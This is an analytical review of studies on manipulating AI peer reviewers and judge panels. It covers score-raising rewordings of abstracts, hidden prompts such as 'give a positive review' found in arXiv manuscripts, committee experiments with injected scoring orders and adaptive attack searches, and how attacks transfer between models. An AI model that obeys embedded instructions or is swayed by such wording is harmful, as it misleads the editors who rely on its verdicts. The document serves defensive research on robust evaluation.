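Papers with low initial scores gained the most. In experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the best of the three strategies succeeded on more than 50% of the papers the model initially scored below 4, raising their scores by at least 1.25 points on average when it succeeded. On papers initially scored from 4 to just under 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time and raised scores by around 0.75 points when it did. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers are particularly unstable when they reject a paper, which would make an automatic first screen easy to reverse.

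Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean. A paper that gets an unusually low score partly by chance will tend to score higher next time, even if nobody edits it, and an unusually high score will tend to fall.

Li, Wang and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean in their own results. Under their standard prompt, giving the evidence more emphasis raised scores by 1.05 points for papers that the model had first scored from 1 to 3, but lowered them by 0.19 for papers it had first scored from 8 to 10. When they grouped the same papers by human scores, they found no such pattern. Regression to the mean would produce this difference between the two groupings, because the human scores don't share the random error in the model's first scores. The limits of the scale have a similar effect, since a paper scored 10 can only stay there or fall.

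Chance is a less likely explanation for most of the gain that Li, Zhang and colleagues report, because they averaged eight reviews. In their example of an unstable verdict, the eight scores range from 3 to 5. The average of eight such scores has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance could plausibly lower it by a few tenths of a point, but hardly by 1.25. The rating scale may also add to the gain, because its steps are uneven. ICLR's rubric describes the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a model that uses only these ratings adds two points when it raises a paper from "reject" to "marginally below the acceptance threshold", but only one point when it raises it from there to "marginally above" the threshold.

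Kaneko's selection of low-scored manuscripts raises the same concern about regression to the mean, but his plain paraphrases provide a rough check. The paraphrases started from the same low scores, so regression should have raised their scores too, and they gained only 0.4 points on the ICLR scale. Unless paraphrasing itself lowers scores, regression accounts for at most about 0.4 points of the gain from the search.

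The design of Li, Wang and colleagues allows a cleaner test because the assertive and cautious versions of a paper start from the same original. Comparing the two versions with each other cancels out any luck in the original's score.

### Which edits raised the scores

These comparisons, averaged over both rewriters, all five reviewers and both review prompts, give a clear order:

| What the rewrite changed | Change in the upward version | Change in the opposite version | Difference |
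|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Scores depended on how strong, new and general the wording made the findings appear, while sophisticated prose made almost no difference. For novelty and breadth, most of the difference came from cautious wording lowering scores, so authors may lose more by describing their work modestly than they gain by promoting it. Changing the emphasis on evidence shifted the share of reviews with a score of 6 or more by 13 percentage points, enough to matter for papers near the threshold.

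Yang and colleagues also found that changing how a paper positions its work was more effective than polishing its presentation. Their program accepted 30.8% of its edited versions overall. It accepted 49.3% of those that rewrote the comparison with earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of existing results. It accepted 27.8% of those that included local polishing of the prose and 26.5% of those that added a formal box describing an algorithm. These rates don't isolate the effect of each edit, because the program chose its strategies in response to the reviews and could use several at once.

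In the same study, stressing a paper's strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms. The judge model, Sonnet 4.5, rated praise as stronger in 86.1% of rounds, and criticism as milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Criticism grew harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, so added praise could outweigh harsher criticism. Answering criticisms may backfire because a paragraph defending the lack of an experiment draws attention to the gap. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three reviewers, so the judge and that reviewer may share some biases.

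Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found little value in responding to a review. They had a model rewrite each paper, review the result and then rewrite it again using the review. On average, this did slightly worse than a second rewrite without any review. Kaneko's large gains from feedback don't necessarily contradict this, because his program tried hundreds of versions and kept the one with the highest score, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues kept whatever the second rewrite produced. Choosing among many versions may matter more than having the reviewer's criticisms.

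Of the three strategies that change only the abstract, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper worked best, particularly with GPT-5.4 Mini. It is also the easiest to defend as honest editing, because Li, Zhang and colleagues told the model to make the abstract clearer and more precise, stay faithful to the paper and avoid hype.

### Is a clearer text simply a better one?

A higher score may be right if the edited abstract explains the work better. Conferences ask reviewers to judge presentation as well as science, and an expert who understands a method may rightly think more highly of it. The studies contain several replies to this objection.

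Li, Zhang and colleagues had the models rate soundness, contribution and presentation separately. After successful attacks, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although the papers' experiments were the same. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that, for most of their models, changes in the overall score tracked changes in the soundness and contribution scores more closely than changes in the presentation score.

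This is good evidence that the models' judgement of the science changed, but weaker evidence that it got worse, since a reader who finally understands what a paper did could also revise an unfair verdict on its soundness. Li, Zhang and colleagues add that the abstracts from their best strategy were slightly less fluent than the originals, measured by how well an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the words. A dense, specific abstract can be harder to predict and still be clearer, so this measure doesn't settle whether the abstracts had improved.

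The results of the paired rewrites are harder to explain as gains in clarity, because an assertive sentence about novelty is not obviously clearer than a cautious one. Yet the assertive versions scored higher with every reviewing model. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem. In half of their tests, Li, Wang and colleagues used a strict prompt, which told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the score difference between versions with strong and weak emphasis on evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

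As a different remedy, Kaneko paraphrased the attacked abstracts again before review. This removed part of the gain, which suggests that some of it depended on particular wording that the paraphrase destroyed. The drop isn't due to the lost wording alone, because any score that a search has picked for being high would tend to fall somewhat on a fresh reading.

Yang and colleagues concede that better clarity can justify a better review, but argue that their gains are larger than clarity justifies. Their main example is a paper on measuring how well certain methods simplify complex data, which tested its measure on two datasets. The model's first review gave the paper 3 out of 10 and included the criticism that two datasets were too few. The program then reworded the paper to describe them as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated this phrase as praise and raised the score to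 6, although it still listed the narrow experiments as a weakness. The new description added no evidence, so this part of the example supports the researchers' argument.

Other parts are less convincing. The first review listed the lack of a computational cost analysis as a weakness, and this criticism disappeared after the program added one to the discussion. Yang and colleagues treat the weakness as having vanished without being resolved. But if the added analysis was correct, it answered the criticism, and a human reviewer should have dropped it too.

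The editing strategies in this study range from good practice to concealment. One narrows claims that are too strong for the evidence. The revised paper then deserves a higher soundness score, because soundness depends partly on whether the evidence supports the claims. Another removes direct admissions that the experiments were insufficient, much as the sleep-drug abstract did not mention the lack of a comparison group. A reviewer who gives a higher score because of this edit knows less about the study than before. A success rate that pools these strategies measures how sensitive a model is to presentation, and only part of that sensitivity is a fault.

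Yang and colleagues emphasise that such edits break no current conference rules and look like normal revision. This makes them difficult to police, since a conference can hardly forbid authors to rewrite a discussion the way it can forbid hidden instructions. It also means that an honest author might submit the same text as a manipulative one.

### Did people confirm that merit was unchanged?

The formal definition requires experts to judge both versions equally good. But in these studies, people mostly checked whether the two versions had the same meaning, which is easier.

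Kaneko asked three doctoral students to compare 64 reworded abstracts with the originals on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant exactly the same meaning. Their averages were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for plain paraphrases. An average of 1.7 means that a student saw some difference in meaning in 15% to 30% of the abstracts. The students also found the texts natural, but they didn't rate the quality of the research or how well the abstracts summarized it.

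Kaneko also compared the models' scores with those human reviewers had given the ICLR papers. On average, the models scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than the reviewers had, but after the attack they scored them higher than the reviewers had. The reviewers had read the original papers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the new abstracts would have raised their scores too.

Li, Zhang and colleagues edited only the abstract, to keep each paper's merit the same. The experiments stayed the same, but the edited abstract could still make inaccurate claims. They describe one strategy as exaggerating the contributions, but they instructed the model in its prompt to avoid exaggeration, so it is unclear how often the resulting abstracts overclaimed. Li, Wang and colleagues relied on instructions to preserve the methods, findings and reported values, and on automatic checks that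 citations, labels and certain equations hadn't changed. Those checks wouldn't catch a sentence that overstates a result.

Yang and colleagues ran the most searching check. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. They rated five aspects from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the aspect was the same in both versions:

| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
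| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

The researchers counted a pair as preserving the scientific content if its ratings averaged at least 80% of the maximum, and 20 of the 30 pairs did. They consider this consistent with unchanged science because the low ratings are concentrated in conclusions and claims. That is reasonable for the experiments themselves, but reviewers also assess a paper's main claims, and a rating of 0.97 means that those claims typically changed in part.

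The changed claims could support either side of the dispute. If the claims became stronger while the evidence stayed the same, soundness scores should have fallen, and a rise is a worse failure than the researchers describe. If the claims were weakened to fit the evidence, a rise was justified. To tell these cases apart, experts would have to score both versions for merit without knowing which was which, and compare the change in their scores with the change in the model's.

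## Whether a panel resists misleading texts

Texts written to mislead a panel are a harder test for it. How well the panel resists them depends on how often they fool each model, whether the same texts fool different models, and how the panel combines the models' answers.

### The arithmetic of an attack on a panel

Suppose a misleading text has the same probability p of fooling each of three models, and fooling one doesn't make it more likely to fool another. It fools the majority if it fools all three (p³) or exactly two (3p²(1 − p)). The total is

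3p² − 2p³.

Suppose a misleading text has probability p of fooling each model in a panel of three, independently of the others. If p is 0.3, the text fools the majority 21.6% of the time, so the panel resists better than one model. If p is 0.7, it fools the majority 78.4% of the time, so the panel does worse than one model. A larger panel widens the difference, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. With seven models, the figures are 12.6% and 87.4%.

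Models also differ in how easily a text fools them. In the phishing experiment described earlier, forged verdicts got past GPT-6 Astra 33% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 28% and the weakest GLM model 11%. If these failures were independent, a majority vote of the three would let through about 14%, more than the GLM model alone.

The models' failures may not be independent, and the panel can then do better or worse than if they were. Suppose that 30 of 100 misleading texts fool each of three models. If the same 30 fool all of them, the panel does no better than one model. If no text fools more than one model, the majority is always right. If every successful text fools exactly two models, the majority is wrong on 45 texts. Which case applies can't be inferred from the number of effective votes on ordinary texts, because models that make different mistakes on honest abstracts may still accept the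 same forged verdict.

### Votes, means and medians

A panel doesn't have to use a majority vote. With three models and independent failures, the chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on how many models it has to fool:

| Models the author must fool | Each fooled 30% of the time | Each fooled 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65.7% | 97.3% |
| At least two | 21.6% | 78.4% |
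| All three | 2.7% | 34.3% |

Keeping a paper if any model votes for it helped to find relevant studies in the medical reviews, but it is also the easiest rule to exploit to inflate a paper's score. In a risk screen, flagging an abstract if any model flags it makes the screen harder to evade, because an author must fool every model. It also causes more false alarms, since one model's misreading is enough to flag an honest abstract.

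For numerical scores, the choice between mean and median matters most when an attack works on only one model. Suppose five models would each give an abstract 4 out of 10, and an embedded instruction makes one of them give it 10. The mean rises to 5.2, while the median stays at 4. If the pass mark is 5, the abstract now passes under the mean but still fails under the median. To raise the median to 10, the instruction would have to work on three of the five models.

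One false score can still move the median a little when the other scores differ. Scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 have a median of 5, which becomes 6 if the lowest score rises to 10. Using the median or the minimum doesn't help against a rewording that slightly raises every model's score. If all five scores rise from 4 to 5, the mean, median and minimum all rise to 5.

### The committee experiment

Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested panels, which they call committees, directly in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They list five models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.2 3B. The committees used a majority vote for verdicts and the median for scores. The models judged 50 items from each of four tasks, which included rating search answers and reviewing code. None of the tasks involved scientific papers. An attack counted as successful if it changed a score by at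 least two points or reversed a choice between two answers.

One attack was a direct order to give a high score. Another put a string of long, rare words before the order, and a third surrounded it with text that seemed relevant to the evaluation. The last was an adaptive search, which repeatedly combined and altered the attack texts that had worked best. The table gives their success rates:

| Attack | Single models, lowest to highest | Five-model committee | Seven-model committee |
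|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 29.8–66.7% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Rare words, then an order | 25.3–55.5% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| Order in a misleading context | 38.5–67.7% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive search | 42.9–73.8% | 26.8% | 19.3% |

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, takes its committee figures for the adaptive search from an earlier article and doesn't report a new experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The thesis adds a result of 39.4% for three models.

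It also claims that committees of five to seven models cut the attack's success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points. The baseline is Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable model, against which the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone. Compared with Claude, the larger committees cut the success rate by 16 to 24 points, and the three-model committee made almost no difference.

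The thesis gives margins of error of 6.1 points for the five-model committee and 5.5 for the seven-model one, about twice as wide as those in the 2025 paper. A sample of 200 trials would produce margins this wide. With so few trials, the advantage of seven models over five could be due to chance for any single attack, although it appears for all four.

Maloyan and Namiot do not state which models belonged to any committee, so the makeup of the seven-member committees is also unclear. Their main text lists five models, and an appendix gives settings for two more, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini, which would make seven.

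The decision rule may explain part of the advantage of seven models. A committee needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision, which meant three votes out of five but five out of seven, because four out of seven is only 57%. If an attack fooled four of the seven models, the committee reached no decision, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted such cases.

If the adaptive search fooled each of the five listed models independently, at the rate published for that model, it would fool a majority of them 66% of the time. Without independence, the figure would still be at least 31%, however the models' errors overlapped, because the five rates add up to an average of 2.93 fooled models per text, and a text that doesn't fool a majority can fool at most two. The reported 26.8% is below this minimum, though 31% is just within the wider margin of error.

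One possible explanation is that each attack was tuned to one model and worked less well on the others. Another is that the committee figures count only changed verdicts. The adaptive search changed single models' verdicts 24.1% to 53.7% of the time, and independent failures at such rates would fool a majority of five roughly 20% to 30% of the time. If the committee figures do count only changed verdicts, comparing them with the 73.8% for Gemma would mix two definitions of success.

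The claim that committees outperformed every other defence has a similar problem. When Maloyan and Namiot combined three filters, 42.1% of the adaptive attacks escaped detection, but this figure counts them whether or not they changed a score. If the attacks that escaped then succeeded at the single-model rates, only 18% to 31% of all the adaptive attacks would have escaped and changed a score, which is about the same as against the larger committees.

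The models are also old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from February 2024. Direct orders mostly fail against newer models, but some forged verdicts still work, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current panel would perform. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a mixed panel can reduce the effect of attacks on its weaker members, but it doesn't establish how much more protection a panel gives than a good single model.

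The thesis concedes that Condorcet's theorem can't explain the committees' success, because the adaptive search fooled each of the three open models more than half the time. It suggests that the committees succeeded because an attack made for one model works only partly on models of a different design. Maloyan and Namiot report that mixed committees resisted attacks significantly better than committees of similar models, but the thesis calls that comparison preliminary.

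### How well attacks transfer between models

An author who doesn't know which models are on a panel can tune a text to mislead a public model and hope that it misleads the others too. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, attacks that had worked on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, depending on the type of attack. They worked on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 22.4% to 35.2% of the time.

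High transfer rates don't prove that models fail on the same texts. When the direct order fooled one open model, it fooled another 62.6% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 61.4% on open models. Success on the first model therefore gave almost no information about success on the second, and the transfer rate was high because the attack usually worked on open models. From open models to the two stronger ones, the transfer rate was 28.7%, compared with an overall success rate of 31.1%.

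Rewording a text to suit one model also raises its scores from other models, though usually by less. Kaneko tuned abstracts to one reviewing model and then had other models review the papers. Averaged over five conferences with different rating scales, the original papers scored 2.7. The reworded versions scored 4.2 to 4.5 from the model they were tuned to and 3.2 to 3.8 from other models, so the gain from other models was about a third to three-fifths as large. He concludes that keeping the reviewing model secret reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

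Yang and colleagues give the gains for every pairing of three models, which makes it possible to estimate the effect on a panel. In this table, the last column is the average of the three gains, or how much the panel's mean score would have risen:

| Model used to tune the paper | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini | Gain in the panel's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
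| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

For papers tuned to Sonnet 4, averaging the panel's three scores would have cut the gain from 2.27 points to 1.29. For papers tuned to Sonnet 4.5, it would have raised the gain slightly, from 1.20 to 1.27, because those edits raised Sonnet 4's scores even more than Sonnet 4.5's. Over all the papers, the panel's mean would have risen by 1.06 points, about a quarter less than the 1.42 points when the tuned model reviewed alone.

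These estimates rest on very little data. Every gain in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about five papers with three reviews each. So the differences between individual pairs may be noise, including Sonnet 4.5's apparent resistance to papers tuned to GPT-5-mini. The average gains were larger between the two Claude models than between Claude and GPT, which is a reason to choose panel members from different families. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as the nine-model panel showed.

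A change of prompt may offer even less protection. Yang and colleagues took papers tuned to ICLR's guidelines and reviewed them under the guidelines of two other conferences. Sonnet 4.5 still raised its scores by 0.60 and 0.53 points. Those conferences score papers from 1 to 6, so the gains are about 11% to 12% of the scale. The gain under ICLR's guidelines was 1.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 13%.

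Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewordings developed on GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash also raised scores with models from the other family, larger models in the same family and other review prompts. Fewer rewordings succeeded after such a change, but the average gain among those that did was largely the same. The similar average is weaker evidence than it seems, because only significant rises counted as successes, which excludes most of the small gains. The lower success rate is more useful for a panel because it means that some rewordings mislead one model but not another.

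### Disagreement as an alarm

When a text fools only some of the panel, the models disagree, and a person can check the text. An author can also cause large disagreements deliberately. Maloyan and Namiot describe "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", a contest on the data-science competition website Kaggle, in which entrants wrote short essays and scored points for making several model judges disagree. Most of the successful entries directly told the judges to give a particular score. The winning essay put a string of rare words before two conflicting demands, one for a 0 and one for a 9. It may have worked because different judges followed different demands and so gave very different scores.

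The contest is evidence that models react differently to the same attack. However, its entrants wanted the models to disagree, while an author who wants a good result needs them to agree on a high score. The contest therefore rewarded the attacks that a check for disagreement would catch.

How often the alarm catches other attacks depends on how strong they are and how much the models' weaknesses overlap. Suppose a text has a 30% chance of fooling each of three models independently. In 87.5% of the cases where it fools at least two of them, the third disagrees. If the chance is 70%, that falls to 56%. If the models are always fooled together, they never disagree about such a text and the alarm never goes off.

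Models also disagree about honest texts. The nine-model panel disagreed on 681 of 1,000 ordinary items from MNLI, so flagging every disagreement would have sent all 681 to a person for review. A better test flags only disagreement that is unusual for the models concerned. If model A normally scores texts two points lower than model B, that gap is no reason for review, but a score three points above B's is.

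Rewordings that raise every score are harder to detect this way. Among the papers that Yang and colleagues tuned to Sonnet 4, the average gain was 1.74 points larger with Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5-mini. Whether that difference would stand out depends on how much the gap between the two models' scores varies among honest papers. For papers tuned to GPT-5-mini, the two models' gains differed by only 0.13 points, so comparing their scores would hardly help detect the rewording.

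Disagreement between repeated runs of one model is a different signal, and it may fall when a text is misleading. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that, for two of the three rewording strategies, a model's eight scores for a paper agreed more closely after a successful attack than before it. Part of this increase in agreement may come from how they defined success, since closely grouped scores make it easier for a rise in score to pass a significance test. Even so, an editor could take consistent scores as a sign of a reliable verdict, although they are no evidence that the text is honest.

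### Attacks aimed at the whole panel

Kaneko, Yang and colleagues, and Li, Zhang and colleagues all tuned each text to one reviewing model at a time. Their transfer results therefore don't measure how well a panel would resist an author who tunes a text to all its members. Such an author could use the same search loop but keep the version with the highest panel median instead of the highest score from one model. If the panel used the minimum score instead of the median, the search would concentrate on whichever model's score was hardest to raise.

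The search that cost Li, Zhang and colleagues about $1 per conference paper would cost only about $5 against a panel of five similarly priced models. An author who didn't know which models were on the panel could run the search against a panel of public models instead.

Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest, based on earlier research on misleading inputs, that tuning against several models or prompts at once would probably improve transfer, but they didn't test this. They did rerun the search with about 17 times the budget on one paper that had resisted the ordinary search, and its score rose by roughly another point, on top of an earlier gain of half a point. A search against a panel might produce smaller gains, because a wording that raises one model's score can leave another's almost unchanged. To find out, a tester would have to run the search against the panel's combined score and then have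 the panel rescore the winning texts to allow for luck.

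## What has been observed in published papers and working review systems

The rewording experiments used roughly 1,400 papers, nearly all of them about artificial intelligence. Studies of published articles cover far more papers and every field, but the abstracts they compare already differ in many ways. Reports from journalists and conference organisers add evidence about what authors and reviewers do.

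### Abstracts that claim to be new

Kousha and Thelwall's *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* covers 99,245 journal articles that UK universities submitted to the REF in 2021. To find novelty claims in the abstracts, the researchers first extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases. Gemma 3 12B picked out 810 that seemed to signal such a claim. The two researchers then rated these independently and kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt" and "study provides new". They removed headings such as "Originality/value" before searching the abstracts, because required headings don't reflect how authors chose to describe their work.

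Of the 98,820 abstracts with an overall ChatGPT score, 17,257 (17.5%) contained at least one of the phrases. These abstracts scored higher on average in all four broad areas of research. On the REF's four-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.080 points in the health and life sciences to 0.106 in the social sciences.

ChatGPT-5 mini also scored originality, significance and rigour separately. In the health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of the 34 REF fields. The four exceptions were arts and humanities fields in which only 11 to 57 abstracts contained a novelty phrase. The phrases are therefore associated mainly with higher originality scores.

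Some phrases were associated with much higher scores than others. Abstracts with "report the first" averaged 3.577 for originality, compared with 3.229 for abstracts that contained only other phrases from the list. For the more common "the first time", the difference was 0.106. Abstracts that combined different kinds of claim, such as being first and using a novel method, scored highest for originality in all four areas.

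### Why the phrases may not cause the scores

Researchers naturally describe novel work as novel, so these differences could appear even if ChatGPT ignored the phrases. Suppose 20 of 100 papers are original and deserve 3.4 points, while the other 80 deserve 3.2. Half of the original papers and a tenth of the others contain a novelty phrase. A scorer that gives every paper the score it deserves will average 3.31 for the 18 papers with a phrase and 3.22 for the 82 without one. The difference of 0.09 is close to those observed, although the wording has no effect in this example.

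A comparison with expert scores could separate the two explanations, because experts should also reward real originality. The researchers subtracted each article's REF percentile rank within its field from its ChatGPT rank. Articles with a novelty phrase ranked more favourably under ChatGPT, relative to the REF, in 33 of the 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. The difference was small in clinical medicine, where the published ranks imply that an article with a phrase did better on this measure than one without in about 54% of random pairs, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference.

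However, the REF deleted its scores for individual articles, so the researchers had to use departmental averages. This alone could produce the result. Suppose a department submits an original four-star paper and a routine two-star paper. Both get the average, 3, as their REF score. A perfect scorer would give them 4 and 2, putting the original paper above its REF score and the routine one below. If only the original paper's abstract claims novelty, the claim will appear to have inflated its score.

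Abstract length is another possible explanation, because longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons. The researchers draw no causal conclusion. The experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues is better evidence that the wording itself matters, because assertive claims of novelty raised the scores of otherwise similar papers. Any such effect could be widespread, since more than one in six abstracts in the REF data already contains a phrase of this kind.

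### Long words and long sentences

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, used the article-level scores that Thelwall gave for the study of repeated runs, which covered six health and life-science fields. They measured how hard each abstract was to read with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the US school grade a reader would need.

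Abstracts that were harder to read tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT. In clinical medicine, reading difficulty had a correlation of 0.329 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.124 with Thelwall's. In public health, the correlations were 0.218 and 0.037. Noise could explain some of this gap, because the ChatGPT scores average many runs and one person's scores are less steady. But to explain the whole gap in clinical medicine, noise would have to make up about 86% of the variation in Thelwall's scores, even if ChatGPT's had none. ChatGPT probably responds more strongly than Thelwall to difficult language, or to something that accompanies it.

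For all 34 fields, the researchers again had to use departmental averages. ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with reading difficulty in 23 fields and fell in one. The REF averages rose in nine and fell in six, including philosophy and modern languages. Noise in the averages would weaken a correlation but wouldn't normally reverse it, so the negative results suggest a real difference between the experts and ChatGPT in those fields. However, differences between departments could also produce these results, even if no expert marked down a difficult abstract.

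The results for length are less consistent. ChatGPT gave longer abstracts significantly higher scores in 22 fields and lower scores in seven. The correlation between length and score was 0.218 in history but −0.311 in clinical medicine, where many journals set strict word limits and require fixed headings. Kousha and Thelwall suggest this style of abstract may explain the negative correlation. If so, length partly reflects where a paper was published, and authors would have no reason to expect a higher score from padding a medical abstract.

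More complex words and sentences hardly changed the scores in an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, which also weakens the case that complex language causes higher scores. They tested whole papers on AI with different reviewing models, so ChatGPT might react differently to medical abstracts. But difficult language in published abstracts may just accompany technical methods or topics that ChatGPT scores highly. There is stronger evidence that authors can raise their scores by asserting novelty than by writing obscurely.

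### Hidden instructions in real manuscripts

Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) identified 17 such manuscripts, all on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for wording typical of hidden prompts, such as "give a positive review", and found 18 papers that contained them. Ten had instructions for the model to review the paper positively, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers used identical sentences, which suggests that authors copied them from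 one another or from a common source.

That source may have been a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia research scientist suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The article also reports that *Nature* independently found 18 papers with such hidden messages. One paper had the instruction in white text at the end of its abstract, so a classifier that extracted abstracts from PDFs could have received it.

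The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the instruction inappropriate and told Nikkei Asia of plans to withdraw the paper from a forthcoming conference. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though conferences ban it.

Lin rejects this defence because an instruction meant only to expose such reviewers wouldn't need to help the author. It could be a request to review a completely different paper, for example. All 18 papers in Lin's count contained requests for praise or acceptance. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, did find a preprint with a hidden instruction to include a telltale phrase and change nothing else in the review.

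KAIST said it had been unaware of the instructions, did not tolerate them and would write guidelines on the use of AI. According to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, the Stevens Institute of Technology was reviewing a paper by one of its staff, and a co-author of two of the papers, at Dalhousie University in Canada, said a colleague had inserted the instructions without his knowledge. Authors withdrew several of the papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them.

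The true number of attempts is probably higher. Lin found no cases on four preprint sites for other fields, including psychology and medicine, but his search could find only familiar wording in public documents. Nikkei Asia, Lin and *Nature* reported similar totals, but that doesn't show they found nearly every case, because searches for the same phrases miss the same papers. Authors can also delete an instruction after review, before they post the paper.

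Murray provides evidence that searching public copies of papers can miss attempts to hide instructions in them. His program compares the text stored in a file with the text a person can see on the page. It caught the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents he had collected, most of them CVs. He then ran it on all 3,257 available papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms, although the organisers had reported finding hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. The authors may have removed the instructions from the final versions, or the program may have missed them.

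### Conference rules and enforcement

ICML discovered its 2025 cases of hidden requests for favourable reviews only after it had decided which papers to accept. With the conference about a week away, the organisers considered rejection too severe and reported the authors to the conference's board instead. ICML's *Publication Ethics* classes such requests as scientific misconduct, even though the conference banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. It compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one.

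ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 is stricter and forbids any text inserted to manipulate a language model. A single violation can lead to the rejection of every paper by the same author. This applies even if some of the paper's authors didn't know about the text, so the kind of ignorance the Dalhousie researcher described would not protect them.

The mass rejections at ICML 2026 punished a different offence, which was reviewers using language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers caught them by hiding their own instructions in the submitted papers. Each instruction told the model to put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. They also checked every match by hand.

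This method exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. Each paper submitted to the conference ICML must come with one person nominated to review other papers. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the nominated reviewer had broken the agreement. These figures count dishonest reviewing and don't show how many authors tried to influence a model.

The operation is also unusually good evidence that embedded instructions work outside the laboratory. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Hundreds of reviewers then pasted text containing the phrases into their reviews, although the method was public for almost the whole review period. But adding two harmless phrases is a smaller request than raising a score, and a model that does the first may not do the second. The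 count also misses reviewers who removed the instruction or rewrote the model's text, so the organisers think they may have caught only the most careless.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that it caused some confusion. One reviewer noticed the hidden text and rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers have asked, the organisers have told them not to penalise individual papers. Anyone who screens papers for hidden instructions now has to establish who inserted them before blaming the authors.

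Conferences also regulate open use of language models. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of a model and take responsibility for its output. It also prohibited false or misleading claims, whether or not a model wrote them, and said it would reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. Rules like these cover invented results, but they may not cover an author who calls a modest advance "the first" of its kind, because that claim can be true.

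### Where machine-written reviews enter decisions

A misleading text can affect a decision only if someone uses a model's assessment, and some conferences now officially supply one. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. According to Lin, these reviews summarised the paper, checked the literature and criticised technical points, but gave no score. Senior committee members saw them before authors and reviewers did.

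When a model's review includes no score, an author can't push a paper over a threshold just by misleading the model, but the review could still influence the people who make the decision. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the report on the AAAI pilot, says that participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for research. Participants also found that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. That last weakness matters for scoring because a score depends on how much weight each problem gets. OpenAI sponsored the conference and provided free use of its models for the pilot. The survey measured how useful people found the reviews, which doesn't show how well the system resists misleading papers.

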